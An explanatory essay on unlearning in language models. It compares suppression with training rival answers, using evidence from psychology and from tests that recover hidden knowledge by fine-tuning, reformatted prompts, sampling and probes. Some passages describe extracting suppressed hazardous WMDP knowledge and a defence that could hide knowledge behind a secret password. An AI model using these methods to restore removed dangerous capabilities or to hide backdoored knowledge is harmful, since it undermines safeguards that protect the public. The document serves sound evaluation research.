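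The network could learn both lists, and did so without difficulty when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them together. It lost the first list because each new training step changed weights that the old answers depended on, and nothing in the training corrected the damage. A retain set provides that correction for the knowledge a developer wants to keep. Nothing protects the knowledge in the forget set, so one might expect training on rival answers to erase a dangerous capability easily.

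Several studies suggest that much of the old learning survives. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut showed that retraining a network on only some of its old associations could help restore the rest. In 1989 Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg retrained a network on material it seemed to have lost, and it relearned the material much faster than it had the first time. In 2022 MohammadReza Davari and colleagues examined image classifiers that had learned several tasks in turn. They fitted a new output layer for an earlier task and left the rest of the network unchanged. Accuracy on that task was often much higher than with the old output layer, so the layers beneath still held much of what the network had learned.

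New learning in these networks could therefore ruin performance on the old task while leaving much of what supported it in place. This favours the view that a rival response mostly hides the old one. But the experiments had no comparison group trained by gradient ascent, so they can't show whether rival learning leaves a weaker trace of the old answer than suppression does.

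## Whether replaced responses return less than extinguished ones in animals and people

The network studies lacked a comparison with suppression, which experiments on conditioning in animals and people can supply. If a rat hears a tone just before a mild electric shock a few times, it starts to freeze whenever it hears the tone. Psychologists have two standard ways of undoing this conditioning. In extinction, the rat hears the tone repeatedly without the shock and gradually stops freezing. In counterconditioning, the tone comes before something pleasant, such as sugar water, and the rat learns to go and drink when it hears the tone.

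Counterconditioning resembles training a model on a rival response, while extinction is closer to suppression. If new learning weakens the old association, fear should return less after counterconditioning than after extinction.

### Four ways a lost response comes back

Williams, Kim and Lattal list four common ways to bring back an extinguished response (*Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear*, 2019). Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann illustrate three of them with the example of someone who has overcome a fear of public speaking (*From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, 2019).

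- **Spontaneous recovery** is a return after time has passed. The person gives no talks for several months, then finds the next one frightening.
- **Renewal** is a return in a different context. The person can speak calmly in a therapist's office but is afraid again at work.
- **Reinstatement** is a return after the unpleasant outcome happens on its own. Classmates laugh at the person, and the fear of speaking comes back. In the laboratory, a rat gets a few shocks without the tone.
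- **Rapid reacquisition** is fast relearning when the signal and the outcome occur together again. The rat hears the tone and gets the shock, as it did originally.

Context can include a person's internal state as well as their location. Carpenter and colleagues mention renewal after a change in that state, such as having caffeine. As with word lists, a response that returns without new training was never fully erased.

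### Two memories for one signal

In *Context, time, and memory retrieval in the interference paradigms of Pavlovian learning*, Bouton (1993) argued that animals keep both the original memory and the new one after extinction and after counterconditioning. The context guides which one they retrieve, and time acts as a kind of context. He thought that existing theories of conditioning put too much weight on failures of learning or storage.

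Experiments from Bouton's laboratory support this for counterconditioning. In 1990 Peck and Bouton first paired a signal with shocks for rats in one chamber, then with food in another. When the rats later received the signal in the food chamber, they responded as if expecting food, but in the shock chamber they froze. Other experiments found that counterconditioned fear also returned with time and after shocks given without the signal. Renewal and spontaneous recovery also occurred when food came first and shocks second, so they are not limited to fear.

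These results show that the old association survives, but not that it keeps its full strength. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, show how extinction can weaken an association and hide what remains. In their basic model, every cue has a weight, and the animal's expectation of a shock is the sum of the weights of the cues present, or zero if the sum is negative. After each trial, the weight of every cue present changes by

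λ × (outcome − expectation)

Here the outcome is 1 for a shock and 0 for no shock, and λ sets the speed of learning.

Suppose the tone has a weight of 1 after conditioning, and extinction takes place in a new chamber with a weight of 0. Each time the tone sounds without a shock, the tone and the chamber lose the same amount of weight. Learning stops when the expectation of shock, which is the sum of the two weights, reaches zero, with the tone at 0.5 and the chamber at −0.5. The rat has stopped freezing in this chamber, but in a neutral one the tone still produces half the original expectation.

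Paskewitz and colleagues explain spontaneous recovery by letting negative weights fade. If the chamber's weight shrinks to −0.25, the expectation rises to 0.25 even though the rat has learned nothing new.

A simple extension of this model favours counterconditioning over extinction. If sugar water counts as −1, the opposite of a shock, the expectation has to fall from 1 to −1 instead of from 1 to 0. If we ignore the time between trials, the tone loses half of that drop and ends at zero, so fear should not return even in a neutral chamber.

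### Shocks, then money

*Unravelling the neurocognitive mechanisms underlying counterconditioning in humans* (Wirz, Houtekamer and colleagues, 2026) compared the two treatments in 48 healthy volunteers, 24 in each group. The volunteers looked at photographs of animals and objects, and half of the photographs in one category came with an electric shock. A few minutes later, both groups saw new photographs without shocks. Everyone had to press a button quickly for each photograph, but people in the counterconditioning group could earn €0.50 for a fast press when the photograph came from the shock category, and they did so about 70% of the time. The next day, both groups saw more photographs, with no shocks or rewards.

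The main measure was how much more a person's pupils widened for the shock category than for the other one. Between the end of the first day and the start of the second, this difference grew after extinction and shrank after counterconditioning. Among the 15 people in each group with enough data, the changes differed significantly between groups (F(1,28) = 6.329, p = 0.018).

The result is weaker than it first appears. At the end of the first day, the counterconditioning group's pupils were still widening more for the shock category, probably because people expected money. They knew they would get none the next day, so this response could have fallen regardless of any change in their fear. Comparing only the start of the second day avoids this problem. The extinction group still responded more, but the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.029), which tests for a difference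 in the predicted direction alone. Skin conductance, which measures sweating, did not differ between the groups.

Participants' pleasantness ratings gave some support to counterconditioning. On the second day, the extinction group rated the shock category as less pleasant than the other, again on a one-tailed test, while the counterconditioning group rated the two about the same. Wirz and colleagues also tested reinstatement by giving three unannounced shocks, but fear did not return in either group, so the test could not show which treatment was better. They did not test renewal or rapid reacquisition.

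Brain scans suggested that the treatments work differently. During extinction, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region thought to inhibit fear responses, became more active in response to the shock category. During counterconditioning, this region was less active for the shock category than for the other one, while the nucleus accumbens, which responds to the prospect of reward, was more active. Wirz and colleagues conclude that counterconditioning is not just a stronger form of extinction. But a treatment that reduces fear differently doesn't necessarily leave a weaker fear memory, and they acknowledge that the effort of earning money may have contributed to the results.

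A surprise memory test makes erasure look less likely. The counterconditioning group recognised photographs from the shock category better than those from the other category, even when the photographs came from the original shock phase. Their scores (correct recognitions minus false alarms) were 0.40 for the shock category and 0.31 for the other, compared with 0.33 and 0.30 in the extinction group. Rewards seem to have strengthened memory of the earlier photographs while reducing the pupil response to their category. Recognising a photograph is different from expecting a shock, but this result would be surprising if the new learning had erased the old.

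The treatment also began within minutes of the shocks, when the memory was fresh. Myers, Ressler and Davis (2006) found in *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time since fear acquisition* that fear hardly returned in rats if extinction began within an hour of conditioning, but returned clearly if extinction began one to three days later. In *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, fear returned in a changed context to a similar degree whether extinction began after 1 day or 27 days. An experiment on older memories would be a better guide to removing knowledge that a model acquired in pretraining.

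### How reliable the human results are

Some other experiments support Wirz and colleagues' finding. In Keller and Dunsmoor's *The effects of aversive-to-appetitive counterconditioning on implicit and explicit fear memory* (2020), each person learned to fear two categories of picture, then went through extinction for one and counterconditioning for the other. A day later, skin conductance responses were lower for the counterconditioned category. *Rewarded extinction increases amygdalar connectivity* (Keller et al., 2021) also found that fear returned less in the short term when people saw pleasant pictures during extinction.

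The wider evidence is mixed. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 242 articles. It cites two studies in which counterconditioning reduced spontaneous recovery, including the one by Wirz and colleagues, and three in which it did not. In one of those three, van Dis and colleagues tested 87 people, using funny film clips as the new outcome. Counterconditioning made no difference to the return of fear, either on the same day or a week later.

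The measurements are also inconsistent. Skin conductance and startle responses, the two most common measures of fear, often disagree. An earlier review cited by Anderson and colleagues found 16 ways of calculating one popular index of recovery across 37 studies. When researchers applied these to the same data, many of the results correlated only weakly. Most experiments test people after about 24 hours, when the return of fear may be strongest, since several found less of it after weeks than after one day.

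Anderson and colleagues did not combine the results statistically because the experiments varied too much, and they found few direct replications. In a widely discussed 2010 experiment, showing people the signal once, ten minutes before extinction, reportedly prevented fear from returning, but only a minority of later studies reproduced the effect. One significant result from 30 people is therefore weak evidence that counterconditioning gives lasting protection.

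### The same signal in another room

Tests that change the context give a clearer result, at least in rats. Holmes, Leung and Westbrook (2016), in *Counterconditioned fear responses exhibit greater renewal than extinguished fear responses*, conditioned rats to fear a signal in one chamber and treated them in another. Rats that got sugar water with the signal (counterconditioning) stopped freezing faster than rats that got the signal alone (extinction). But when both groups returned to the original chamber, the counterconditioned rats froze more, and their fear did not decline over eight further presentations of the signal.

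The sugar water might have made the treatment chamber more distinctive, so the rats noticed the move more. Holmes and colleagues therefore gave each rat both treatments in the same chamber, with a different signal for each. The counterconditioned signal still caused more freezing after the move than the extinguished one.

They then conditioned four signals in chamber A. In chamber B, the rats got sugar water with one signal (counterconditioning) and nothing with another (extinction). In chamber C, they got the same two treatments with the other two signals, so B and C had the same history of shocks and sugar. When the rats met the signals from B in chamber B, they froze less to the counterconditioned one than to the extinguished one, but when they met those signals in chamber C, they froze more to the counterconditioned one.

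A final experiment tested whether frustration at the missing sugar water could explain the result. Every test combined a counterconditioned signal with an extinguished one, so the rats always had some reason to expect sugar. They froze more when the counterconditioned signal, rather than the extinguished one, was presented outside the chamber where it had been treated.

These experiments used small groups, and extinguished fear returned less than in most other studies. Holmes and colleagues suggest that the rats paid little attention to chamber B because they had already learned to drink there. This could have exaggerated the gap between the treatments. Even so, the results contradict the simple arithmetic by which sugar water should remove more of the old association.

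One explanation is that an unexpected reward helps the animal distinguish its present situation from its past one. The animal then forms a separate memory for the new situation and leaves the old memory largely unchanged. *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* supports a similar idea with experiments on gradual extinction. Rats that got progressively weaker shocks after conditioning showed little fear in later tests of spontaneous recovery and reinstatement. Small changes may let an animal revise the old memory instead of forming a new one, as it would after a large surprise.

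People may respond differently from rats. Wirz and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which people learned which foods caused allergic reactions. Counterconditioning reduced the return of these beliefs in a new setting but not in the original one. The rats did worse in both kinds of setting.

### Replacing the shock with something neutral

Money and sugar water add a reward as well as a new outcome. Dunsmoor, Campese and colleagues (2015) tested a new outcome without a reward by replacing the expected shock with a surprising but neutral tone. They reasoned that a missing shock may be too weak a signal for an animal or a person to learn from. Fear recovered less with the tone than after ordinary extinction. In a 2026 comparison by Laing and Dunsmoor, which Anderson and colleagues cite, a neutral new outcome reduced spontaneous recovery more than counterconditioning did.

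Surprise seems to help in these experiments but do harm in those of Holmes and colleagues, perhaps because of where testing took place. Dunsmoor and colleagues tested their rats in the treatment chamber, while Holmes and colleagues found the worst results outside the place of treatment. A surprising outcome could therefore produce strong new learning that is closely tied to its context. Holmes and colleagues left open whether a neutral outcome would also increase renewal.

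### From animals to models

For a language model, the closest equivalent of a changed context is a changed prompt. A developer might train rival answers to short quiz questions, and a user might then ask for the same facts in another language or as part of a long report. If models behaved like the rats in Holmes and colleagues' experiments, training rival answers would score better than suppression on quiz questions and worse elsewhere. An evaluation that used only the training format would then favour the wrong method.

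Research on extinction suggests some ways to reduce this risk. Carpenter and colleagues report that extinction in several contexts, or with several versions of the signal, reduces renewal in laboratory experiments and in the treatment of phobias. A developer could similarly vary the wording and format of the training questions. Paskewitz and colleagues note that renewal tends to be weak when extinction takes place where the fear was learned. Training rival answers in text that resembles the pretraining material might therefore help, though this is only an analogy.

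Rapid reacquisition resembles fine-tuning a treated model on the lost material. Reinstatement is a looser match for fine-tuning on related material, because it repeats the old outcome, a shock, without the signal. Spontaneous recovery has no direct counterpart, because a saved model's weights don't change over time and so no inhibition can fade without further training. Training on other subjects could bring an old answer back, but that would be an effect of the new training. The main human evidence for counterconditioning therefore concerns spontaneous recovery, which a stored model cannot undergo.

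The experiments with rewards also differ from training a model on false answers, because money can make people more alert, while a false answer has no comparable value to a model. The experiments with a neutral tone are closer to this training, because they change the outcome without making it pleasant.

A developer also needs to remove knowledge, while most of these experiments measure fear. Someone whose pupils no longer widen at a picture of an animal may still remember that the animal pictures came with shocks, and retaining that kind of knowledge would count as a failure in capability removal.

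In people, preventing spontaneous recovery does not guarantee slower relearning. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Thompson, McEvoy and Lipp, who gave people occasional shocks during extinction. Fear did not return on its own afterwards, but this did not necessarily keep people from relearning it when the signal and the shock occurred together again.

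## How to tell whether the old knowledge is still in the weights

Relearning speed is one of the oldest measures of memory. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), learned lists of nonsense syllables by heart and timed himself again when he relearned them later. Even lists he could no longer recite took less work the second time. Savings express this reduction as a percentage of the original effort:

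Savings = 100 × (L − R) / (L − 85)

L is the number of seconds Ebbinghaus took to learn eight lists of 13 syllables, and R is the number he took to relearn them. Both include about 85 seconds for reciting the lists without a mistake, so he subtracted that time from L to get the time he had spent learning. If he took 1,085 seconds at first and 735 the next day, he saved 350 of the 1,000 seconds he had spent learning, or 35%. His actual savings were about 58% after 19 minutes, 34% after a day and 20% after a month. By then they were shrinking so slowly that he expected some effect of the first learning to last indefinitely.

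Ebbinghaus also suggested using savings to study interference. After learning a list, a person would memorise new combinations of the same syllables, then relearn the original list. Any extra work in relearning would show how far the new combinations had weakened the old links. A developer who trains a model on false answers similarly needs to know how far that training has weakened the model's original knowledge.

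### Pairs that people could neither recall nor recognise

*A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) describes a test that the psychologist Thomas Nelson designed in 1971 to measure savings, or faster relearning, for individual associations. People learn pairs of numbers and nouns, such as 17-doctor, and take a recall test some time later. They then study pairs they missed, some unchanged and the rest shuffled, so that 17 might now go with "chair". All the numbers and nouns come from the original list, so if people learn the unchanged pairs faster than the shuffled ones, they must have kept something of the original links.

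Nelson reported in 1978 that people had savings even for pairs they could neither recall nor recognise. Groninger and Groninger suspected that his method had put recognition at a disadvantage, because his participants had learned the pairs by practising recall. They had 35 students learn 20 number-noun pairs by practising recognition, and tested them two to four weeks later. The students first tried to recall each noun, then to match all the numbers with the nouns.

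The students failed both tests on some pairs. After studying these once more, they recalled 38.3% of the unchanged pairs and 25.3% of the shuffled ones. The gap was wider for pairs they had recognised but not recalled, at 60% versus 27%. The old link may have caused some of the difference by making shuffled pairs harder to learn, but it could only have done so if it had survived.

A multiple-choice evaluation tests recognition. The students' results suggest that a model could score no better than guessing on one and still have a trace of the old knowledge.

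### A control that never learned the material

Ebbinghaus could compare relearning with his own first attempt. A language model first learns a fact during pretraining, mixed in with everything else, so nobody knows how many steps that fact took. An evaluator needs a control instead, ideally a model with the same design and training except that it never saw the material. Savings are then

Savings = 100 × (control's steps − treated model's steps) / control's steps

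If the control needs 400 steps to reach a chosen accuracy and the treated model needs 100, the savings are 75%. The treated model's 100 steps mean little without the control. Deeb and Roger consider the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with using relearning speed to judge removal. Shilov and colleagues had such a baseline in their Wikipedia experiment, a model trained without biology articles. Compared with that model, the model treated with RMU had savings of about 85%.

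The percentage is harder to interpret than it looks. Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, show when it equals the fraction of a memory that remains. Suppose memory strength grows by the same amount, v, in every second of study. A list that takes L seconds to learn reaches strength vL. If a fraction f survives, relearning has to supply the rest:

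vL = f × vL + vR

Dividing by vL and rearranging gives (L − R)/L = f, however strong the memory was at first. The assumption of steady growth fits Ebbinghaus's data well. When he repeated lists between 0 and 64 times and relearned them a day later, the relearning time fell almost linearly with the number of repetitions, from 1,270 seconds to 454.

Savings show that a model relearned faster than the control, which is enough to detect a trace of the old knowledge. But savings of 80% don't mean that twice as much knowledge remains as with savings of 40%, because networks don't learn at a steady rate. In the four-answer example, steps of the same size moved the scores by very different amounts depending on how probable the answer already was.

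Slow relearning is also ambiguous, because a treatment that damages the model, or a defence such as SpecDef that destabilises fine-tuning, can slow all learning and so hide a trace of the old knowledge. To check for this, an evaluator could adapt Nelson's shuffled pairs, teaching the treated model the true answers to half of the forgotten questions and shuffled answers to the other half. General damage should slow learning on both halves, while a trace should help only with the true answers. The control should go through the same procedure, because true answers may be easier to learn simply because they are more plausible.

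If the treatment taught false answers, the control needs that training as well. A model needs some training steps to abandon a confident false answer, whether or not it ever knew the true one. If the control hadn't been taught the false answers, these extra steps would look like evidence that the old knowledge was gone.

Expense is a more basic obstacle, because training a full-sized control model from scratch costs as much as the retraining that removal methods are supposed to avoid. Evaluators can instead use small models, or teach a model invented facts and then try to remove them, since any model that wasn't taught them can serve as a control. But Deeb and Roger found that some removal methods looked much more robust on invented facts learned in fine-tuning than on real facts learned in pretraining, and they recommend testing on facts from pretraining.

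### Restoring some memories by retraining on others

Another way to reduce the risk of reteaching the answers is to retrain a model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on the rest. Harvey and Stone (1995) trace the underlying effect to work by Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski in 1986. In a later reproduction, cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, a small network learned to link 20 written words to their meanings and then lost half its weights at random. Retraining it on 18 of the words partly restored the other two.

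Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, taught a network 100 associations between random patterns of ten binary digits, then trained it on five new associations until its performance on the old ones suffered. When they retrained it on 50 of the original 100, its performance on the other 50 at first improved almost as much. The same happened when they retrained it on only ten.

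The patterns were random, so the network could not have inferred one association from another. Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that a network spreads each association over many weights, and each weight helps store many associations. New learning moves the weights away from values that suited all the old associations. Retraining on a few of them pushes the weights back towards those values, which also improves recall of the others.

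For a simple linear network, one can calculate how much a small amount of retraining on association A should help association B, compared with the same amount of retraining on B itself. The ratio of the two benefits is the cosine of the angle between the weight changes that would reduce each association's error fastest. At 60 degrees, B gets half the benefit of direct retraining, and at 90 degrees it gets none.

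Other researchers later named the effect free-lunch learning. *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) measures it by teaching a network two sets of associations, letting it partly forget both, retraining it on only one, and then checking how much the error on the other falls. Harvey and Stone had also found that training on a new, unrelated set usually improves imperfect recall of the old one.

The effect depends on how the network forgot. Stone, Jupp and Friston (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, proved that if weights decay, relearning some associations makes the others worse. In Medical Xpress (2008), Jupp attributed the difference to the forgetting rather than the relearning. Decayed weights can still hold traces of the old learning, so a test that retrains a model on some facts could miss traces of the rest. Of the removal methods described earlier, UNDO is closest to decay because it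 shrinks the weights, although it then repairs the model with further training.

### Retraining on T and testing V

Deeb and Roger turned the idea into a test for language models, which they call retraining on T (RTT):

1. Collect facts that the original model knows and that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply the removal method to all of them.
3. Divide the facts at random into a training set, T, and a validation set, V.
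4. Fine-tune the treated model on T, then test it on V.

T contains no information about V, so any knowledge of V that reappears after fine-tuning on T must already have been in the weights. The fine-tuning only makes the model more likely to answer questions of that kind again. Deeb and Roger used plain sentences for removal and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because a method should remove a fact and not just one way of expressing it.

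Their strict definition of removal requires the treated weights to carry no information about the correct answer, and accuracy on V gives a rough estimate of that information. If a question has four equally likely answers, knowing the right one is worth two bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, sets a minimum for the information behind an accuracy of a:

Information ≥ 2 − H(a) − (1 − a) × log₂(3)

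H(a) = −a × log₂(a) − (1 − a) × log₂(1 − a) is the uncertainty about whether any given answer is right. The minimum is zero bits at 25% accuracy and two bits at 100%.

Suppose three models take the test, with these invented results:

| Model | Accuracy on V before retraining | Accuracy on V after retraining on T |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 82% |
| Treated | 30% | 66% |
| Never learned the facts | 25% | 28% |

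The treated model's 66% implies that its weights held at least 0.54 bits per fact on average. Deeb and Roger summarise such results with a recovery rate:

Recovery rate = treated model's accuracy on V after retraining / original model's accuracy on V after retraining

Here it is 66/82, or 80%. The original model goes through the same retraining because practice with the question format can raise its score too.

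The recovery rate of 80% includes correct guesses, so it doesn't show that 80% of the knowledge survived. The model that never learned the facts would have a rate of 28/82, or 34%, from guessing alone. Subtracting its score of 28 from the other two scores gives (66 − 28)/(82 − 28), or 70%, which is a better estimate of how much of the original advantage came back.

The control's score can exceed the guessing rate even if the facts are independent. In Deeb and Roger's test with randomly generated birthdays, a model with no earlier training on them scored 31.2% on V after retraining on T, although guessing should give 25%. They reported the best result from several learning rates and stopping points, which would have raised the figure by chance. The same selection raises a treated model's score, which is another reason to compare it with a control instead of with 25%.

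Finding enough independent facts is difficult. Deeb and Roger started with the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in the WMDP benchmark and removed near-duplicates and questions that relied on a shared skill. Their filter was deliberately aggressive and left only 785. The test is also hard to apply to a whole skill such as programming, because practising one part of it helps with the others.

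### Checking the test on knowledge known to be hidden

To test whether retraining on T can detect hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew where the knowledge was. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze those layers and trained the second half with gradient difference to suppress some of the birthdays.

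The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, which made the test harder because the model could not just stop answering all questions about birthdays. After suppression, it correctly answered 35% of the questions about the birthdays it was meant to forget and 82% of those about the retained ones. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the birthdays it was meant to forget to 83%.

This is good evidence that the test can expose suppressed knowledge, even when the model hides only some facts of the same kind. Recovering the birthdays took fewer attempts than suppressing them. But the model had learned these facts in fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger were unsure how well the result would apply to knowledge hidden in more natural ways. They also used gradient difference, so they did not check whether the test would find a fact hidden behind a rival answer.

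The test can miss surviving knowledge if the model is hard to fine-tune. Deeb and Roger tried it on RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. Some training settings recovered little, but the best ones restored accuracy to about the level of an undefended model. A result from only one or two settings would have been misleading. A more effective defence could prevent any fine-tuning an evaluator tries from recovering the knowledge, while still letting someone with a secret password access it.

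### Why rival answers might pass too easily

Retraining on T works best when one habit hides all the facts. If gradient ascent has taught a model to avoid the whole subject, retraining it to answer questions in T should also weaken that avoidance for V. Training on false answers may instead teach the model a separate false answer to each question, and correcting those in T need not affect those in V.

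A simple example shows how much this could distort the result. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and the original model scores the true one 5 points above each of the others, giving it a probability of about 98%. Suppression then lowers the true answer's score by 8 points on every question through a single shared mechanism. If retraining on T removes that mechanism, the true answers in V return to 98%.

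Suppose that training on false answers leaves the true answer's score unchanged and raises one false answer 8 points above the other two false answers. The probability of the true answer falls to about 5%. If retraining on T corrects only the false answers in T, the true answers in V stay at 5%, and the test fails to detect the old association even though, by assumption, it has kept its full strength.

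Deeb and Roger expect that the test may fail if a model hides each fact in a separate part of the network, such as a different layer. The test did recover most of the pretrained facts they tried to remove with false answers, so this failure is not inevitable. But if rival answers did better than suppression on this test, that could be because they hide facts one by one rather than weaken the old associations.

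An evaluator could look for the old knowledge by checking the model's second choice. In the example, replacing the false answer with a new wrong option that the model has no reason to favour raises the true answer from 5% back to 98%. Barnes and Underwood's MMFR test let people write down both responses for a similar reason. Accuracy well below chance is also a warning sign, because a model with no knowledge of the answer would not avoid it so consistently.

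This check won't catch every case, since training on a false answer might also push the true one below the other options without removing it. An evaluator could also compare relearning speeds by retraining the model on the V facts themselves, alongside a control that had learned the same false answers but never the true ones. If the two took equally long, that would be much better evidence that the false answers had weakened the old associations.

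### Changing the question and asking again

Some tests check for surviving knowledge without retraining the model. The simplest is to ask for the knowledge differently, for example in another language or as a multiple-choice question. Deeb and Roger cite a study in which new question formats recovered information from a model treated with an earlier version of WHP+. In another study, people writing prompts by hand got hazardous information out of a model treated with RMU, although many automated attempts had failed.

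If a new prompt format recovers the knowledge, that is strong evidence that it is still in the weights, because only the prompt has changed, provided the prompt does not give the answer away. Failure to recover it is much weaker evidence that it is gone, since nobody can try every prompt. As with Holmes and colleagues' rats, a response can look well suppressed where the treatment happened and return elsewhere.

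Repeated sampling keeps the question the same and asks it many times. If the model gives the true answer with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 2% chance of producing the true answer, that answer has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 200 attempts. A model choosing at random among 50 answers would do equally well, so the true answer's appearance alone does not show that the knowledge is still in the weights. The evaluator has to check whether the true answer appears more often than comparable wrong ones, or more often than it does in a control. Anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities directly instead of sampling.

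Repeated sampling tends to make suppression look better, while retraining on T may do the same for training on rival answers. In the four-answer example, sampling would soon find the old answer after 20 steps of rival training but almost never after 20 steps of gradient ascent. A very low output probability, however, does not show whether the earlier layers still hold the fact. A comparison that used only one of these tests could therefore favour the wrong kind of training.

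### Probing the activations

Knowledge can also be present inside a network without affecting its answers. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the network's activations. A probe might learn to tell true statements from false ones using the activations at one layer. If it then succeeds on facts it was not trained on, the activations must contain information about those facts.

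The probe has its own weights, so it can learn patterns unrelated to the old knowledge, such as a tendency for true statements to be longer. Training the same probe on a control model would reveal this. Davari and colleagues' new output layers for image classifiers worked much like the probe, reading out knowledge that the old output layer no longer used.

Researchers usually test for remaining knowledge with linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations. Deeb and Roger consider these probes too weak to detect everything in the weights. Probes on models treated with RMU do not reach high accuracy, even though carefully written prompts can still extract the information. This is probably because a probe reads only the activations produced by a particular prompt. If RMU scrambles an early step in the computation, the fact may never reach the layer that the probe reads,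 even though the weights still store it.

### Relearning from loosely related text

Someone trying to restore a capability may not have any of the material the developer removed. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned treated models on text related to the forgotten material that did not contain the answers.

In one experiment, researchers made a Llama model memorise part of a Harry Potter novel, then used several methods to suppress the memorised text. They gave the model the first half of 15 short passages and measured how closely its continuations matched the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.84 before suppression and 0.19 after gradient ascent. Fine-tuning on general facts about the main characters, with none of the novel's wording, raised it to 0.78. When the text had been suppressed with negative preference optimisation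 (NPO) instead, the same fine-tuning raised the score from 0.03 to 0.72. A model can't work out an author's exact sentences from general facts about the characters, so this is strong evidence that much of the text was still in the weights.

Hu and colleagues also tested a treatment that trains the model on alternative text in place of the original, a form of rival response. They then fine-tuned the treated model on Harry Potter text after removing every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". When the treatment had been brief, the model produced her name again more than 70% of the time. Longer treatment made the name harder to recover, which could mean that the old association was weaker or that the rival was stronger.

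The results on hazardous knowledge are less clear. Hu and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B questions from WMDP without the answer options, and had GPT-4 rate its replies from 1 to 10. The average was 5.9 for the original model, 1.3 after gradient ascent, and 6.2 after fine-tuning on public background articles. For Llama 3 8B, the averages were 3.7, 2.4 and 4.0. Both models ended slightly above their original scores, so the fine-tuning probably did more than restore old knowledge. It may have taught them some relevant science or made them more likely to answer. Fine-tuning a control on the same articles would help separate these effects. GPT-4 also rated the replies for relevance rather than accuracy, so the scores don't show how many answers were correct.

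How much suppressed knowledge returns depends heavily on the text used for fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues had another Llama model memorise sequences of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, and then suppressed them. Fine-tuning on the sequences cut off after "Anthony" could also bring back "Mark". The pair returned in 100% of tests if it had appeared seven times in the original sequences, in 23% if three times, and never if only once. Other text worked less well. Women's names restored the pair in 20% of tests, and gibberish and Japanese text ending in "Anthony" each did so in 9%.

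Someone who had tried only gibberish might have concluded that the pair was almost gone. More fine-tuning can make recovery less likely, as it did after about 40 steps in a separate experiment with invented authors. The result can also depend on the test format. Hu and colleagues found that a model treated with RMU easily relearned to answer multiple-choice questions but not to complete sentences.

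The tests therefore differ in what they can detect:

| Test | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning speed, compared with a never-trained control | Something in the weights makes the old material easier to learn | The treatment may have slowed learning and hidden a trace |
| Retraining on T and testing V | The weights still contain facts that T could not have taught | A separate rival or block may hide each fact, or fine-tuning may have used the wrong settings |
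| Changed question formats | The model can still use the knowledge without retraining | A format that nobody tried may work |
| Repeated sampling, compared with wrong answers or a control | The model still favours the true answer over comparable wrong ones | The answer may be too improbable to appear but easy to restore |
| Probes tested on new facts, compared with a control | The activations still carry information about the facts | The facts may be in the weights without reaching the activations that the probe reads |
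| Relearning from related text, compared with a control | The text restored knowledge that it could not have taught | The text may have been too distant from the facts, or the fine-tuning too short or too long |

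## Direct tests of rival answers in language models

Deeb and Roger compared rival answers with suppression in the same model and on the same facts. They applied gradient difference, RMU, or training on incorrect answers to Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They then retrained each resulting model on some of the facts and tested it on the rest.

### Incorrect answers against gradient ascent

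The model had learned three of their four sets of facts in pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge), and the hazard-related questions that had passed their filter. The fourth set was birth years for randomly generated names, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. They ran each test on two splits, each with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. Sampling error on the combined 314 answers is at most about 5.5 percentage points.

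Deeb and Roger adjusted the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. Within that limit, training on incorrect answers lowered accuracy on the pretrained facts less than gradient difference and RMU did. Retraining then restored most of the lost accuracy, with a recovery rate on pretrained facts of at least 88% for every method. The retain term does not explain this recovery, because retraining often restored the facts even when they left that term out.

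This is discouraging for all three methods, but it doesn't show which one leaves the least of the original knowledge behind. Deeb and Roger limited each method's side effects but did not ensure that the methods caused equal forgetting. Training on incorrect answers had caused the least forgetting before retraining began, so the nearly full recovery afterward is unsurprising. A fair comparison would continue both gradient ascent and training on incorrect answers until each had eliminated the same share of correct answers, with the same loss of other knowledge, and only then retrain.

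Their incorrect answers were also weak rivals. With equal training on all three wrong options, the model could do no better than give each a probability of one third, for an average loss of log 3, or about 1.1. No wrong answer could become dominant, whereas Barnes and Underwood's participants practised one new adjective for each syllable. A model that learned this perfectly would also reveal the correct option by elimination, because it would be the only one the model never chose.

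For the birth years, the recovery rate was still high after RMU but under 35% after gradient difference and after incorrect answers. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate of about a third would mean that the model recovered almost none of the birth years, since the control that never learned them also scored 31.2%.

In an earlier version of this experiment, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and retraining no longer recovered most of the information after unlearning with gradient difference or incorrect answers. The result needs replication because a few repeated names were enough to reverse it.

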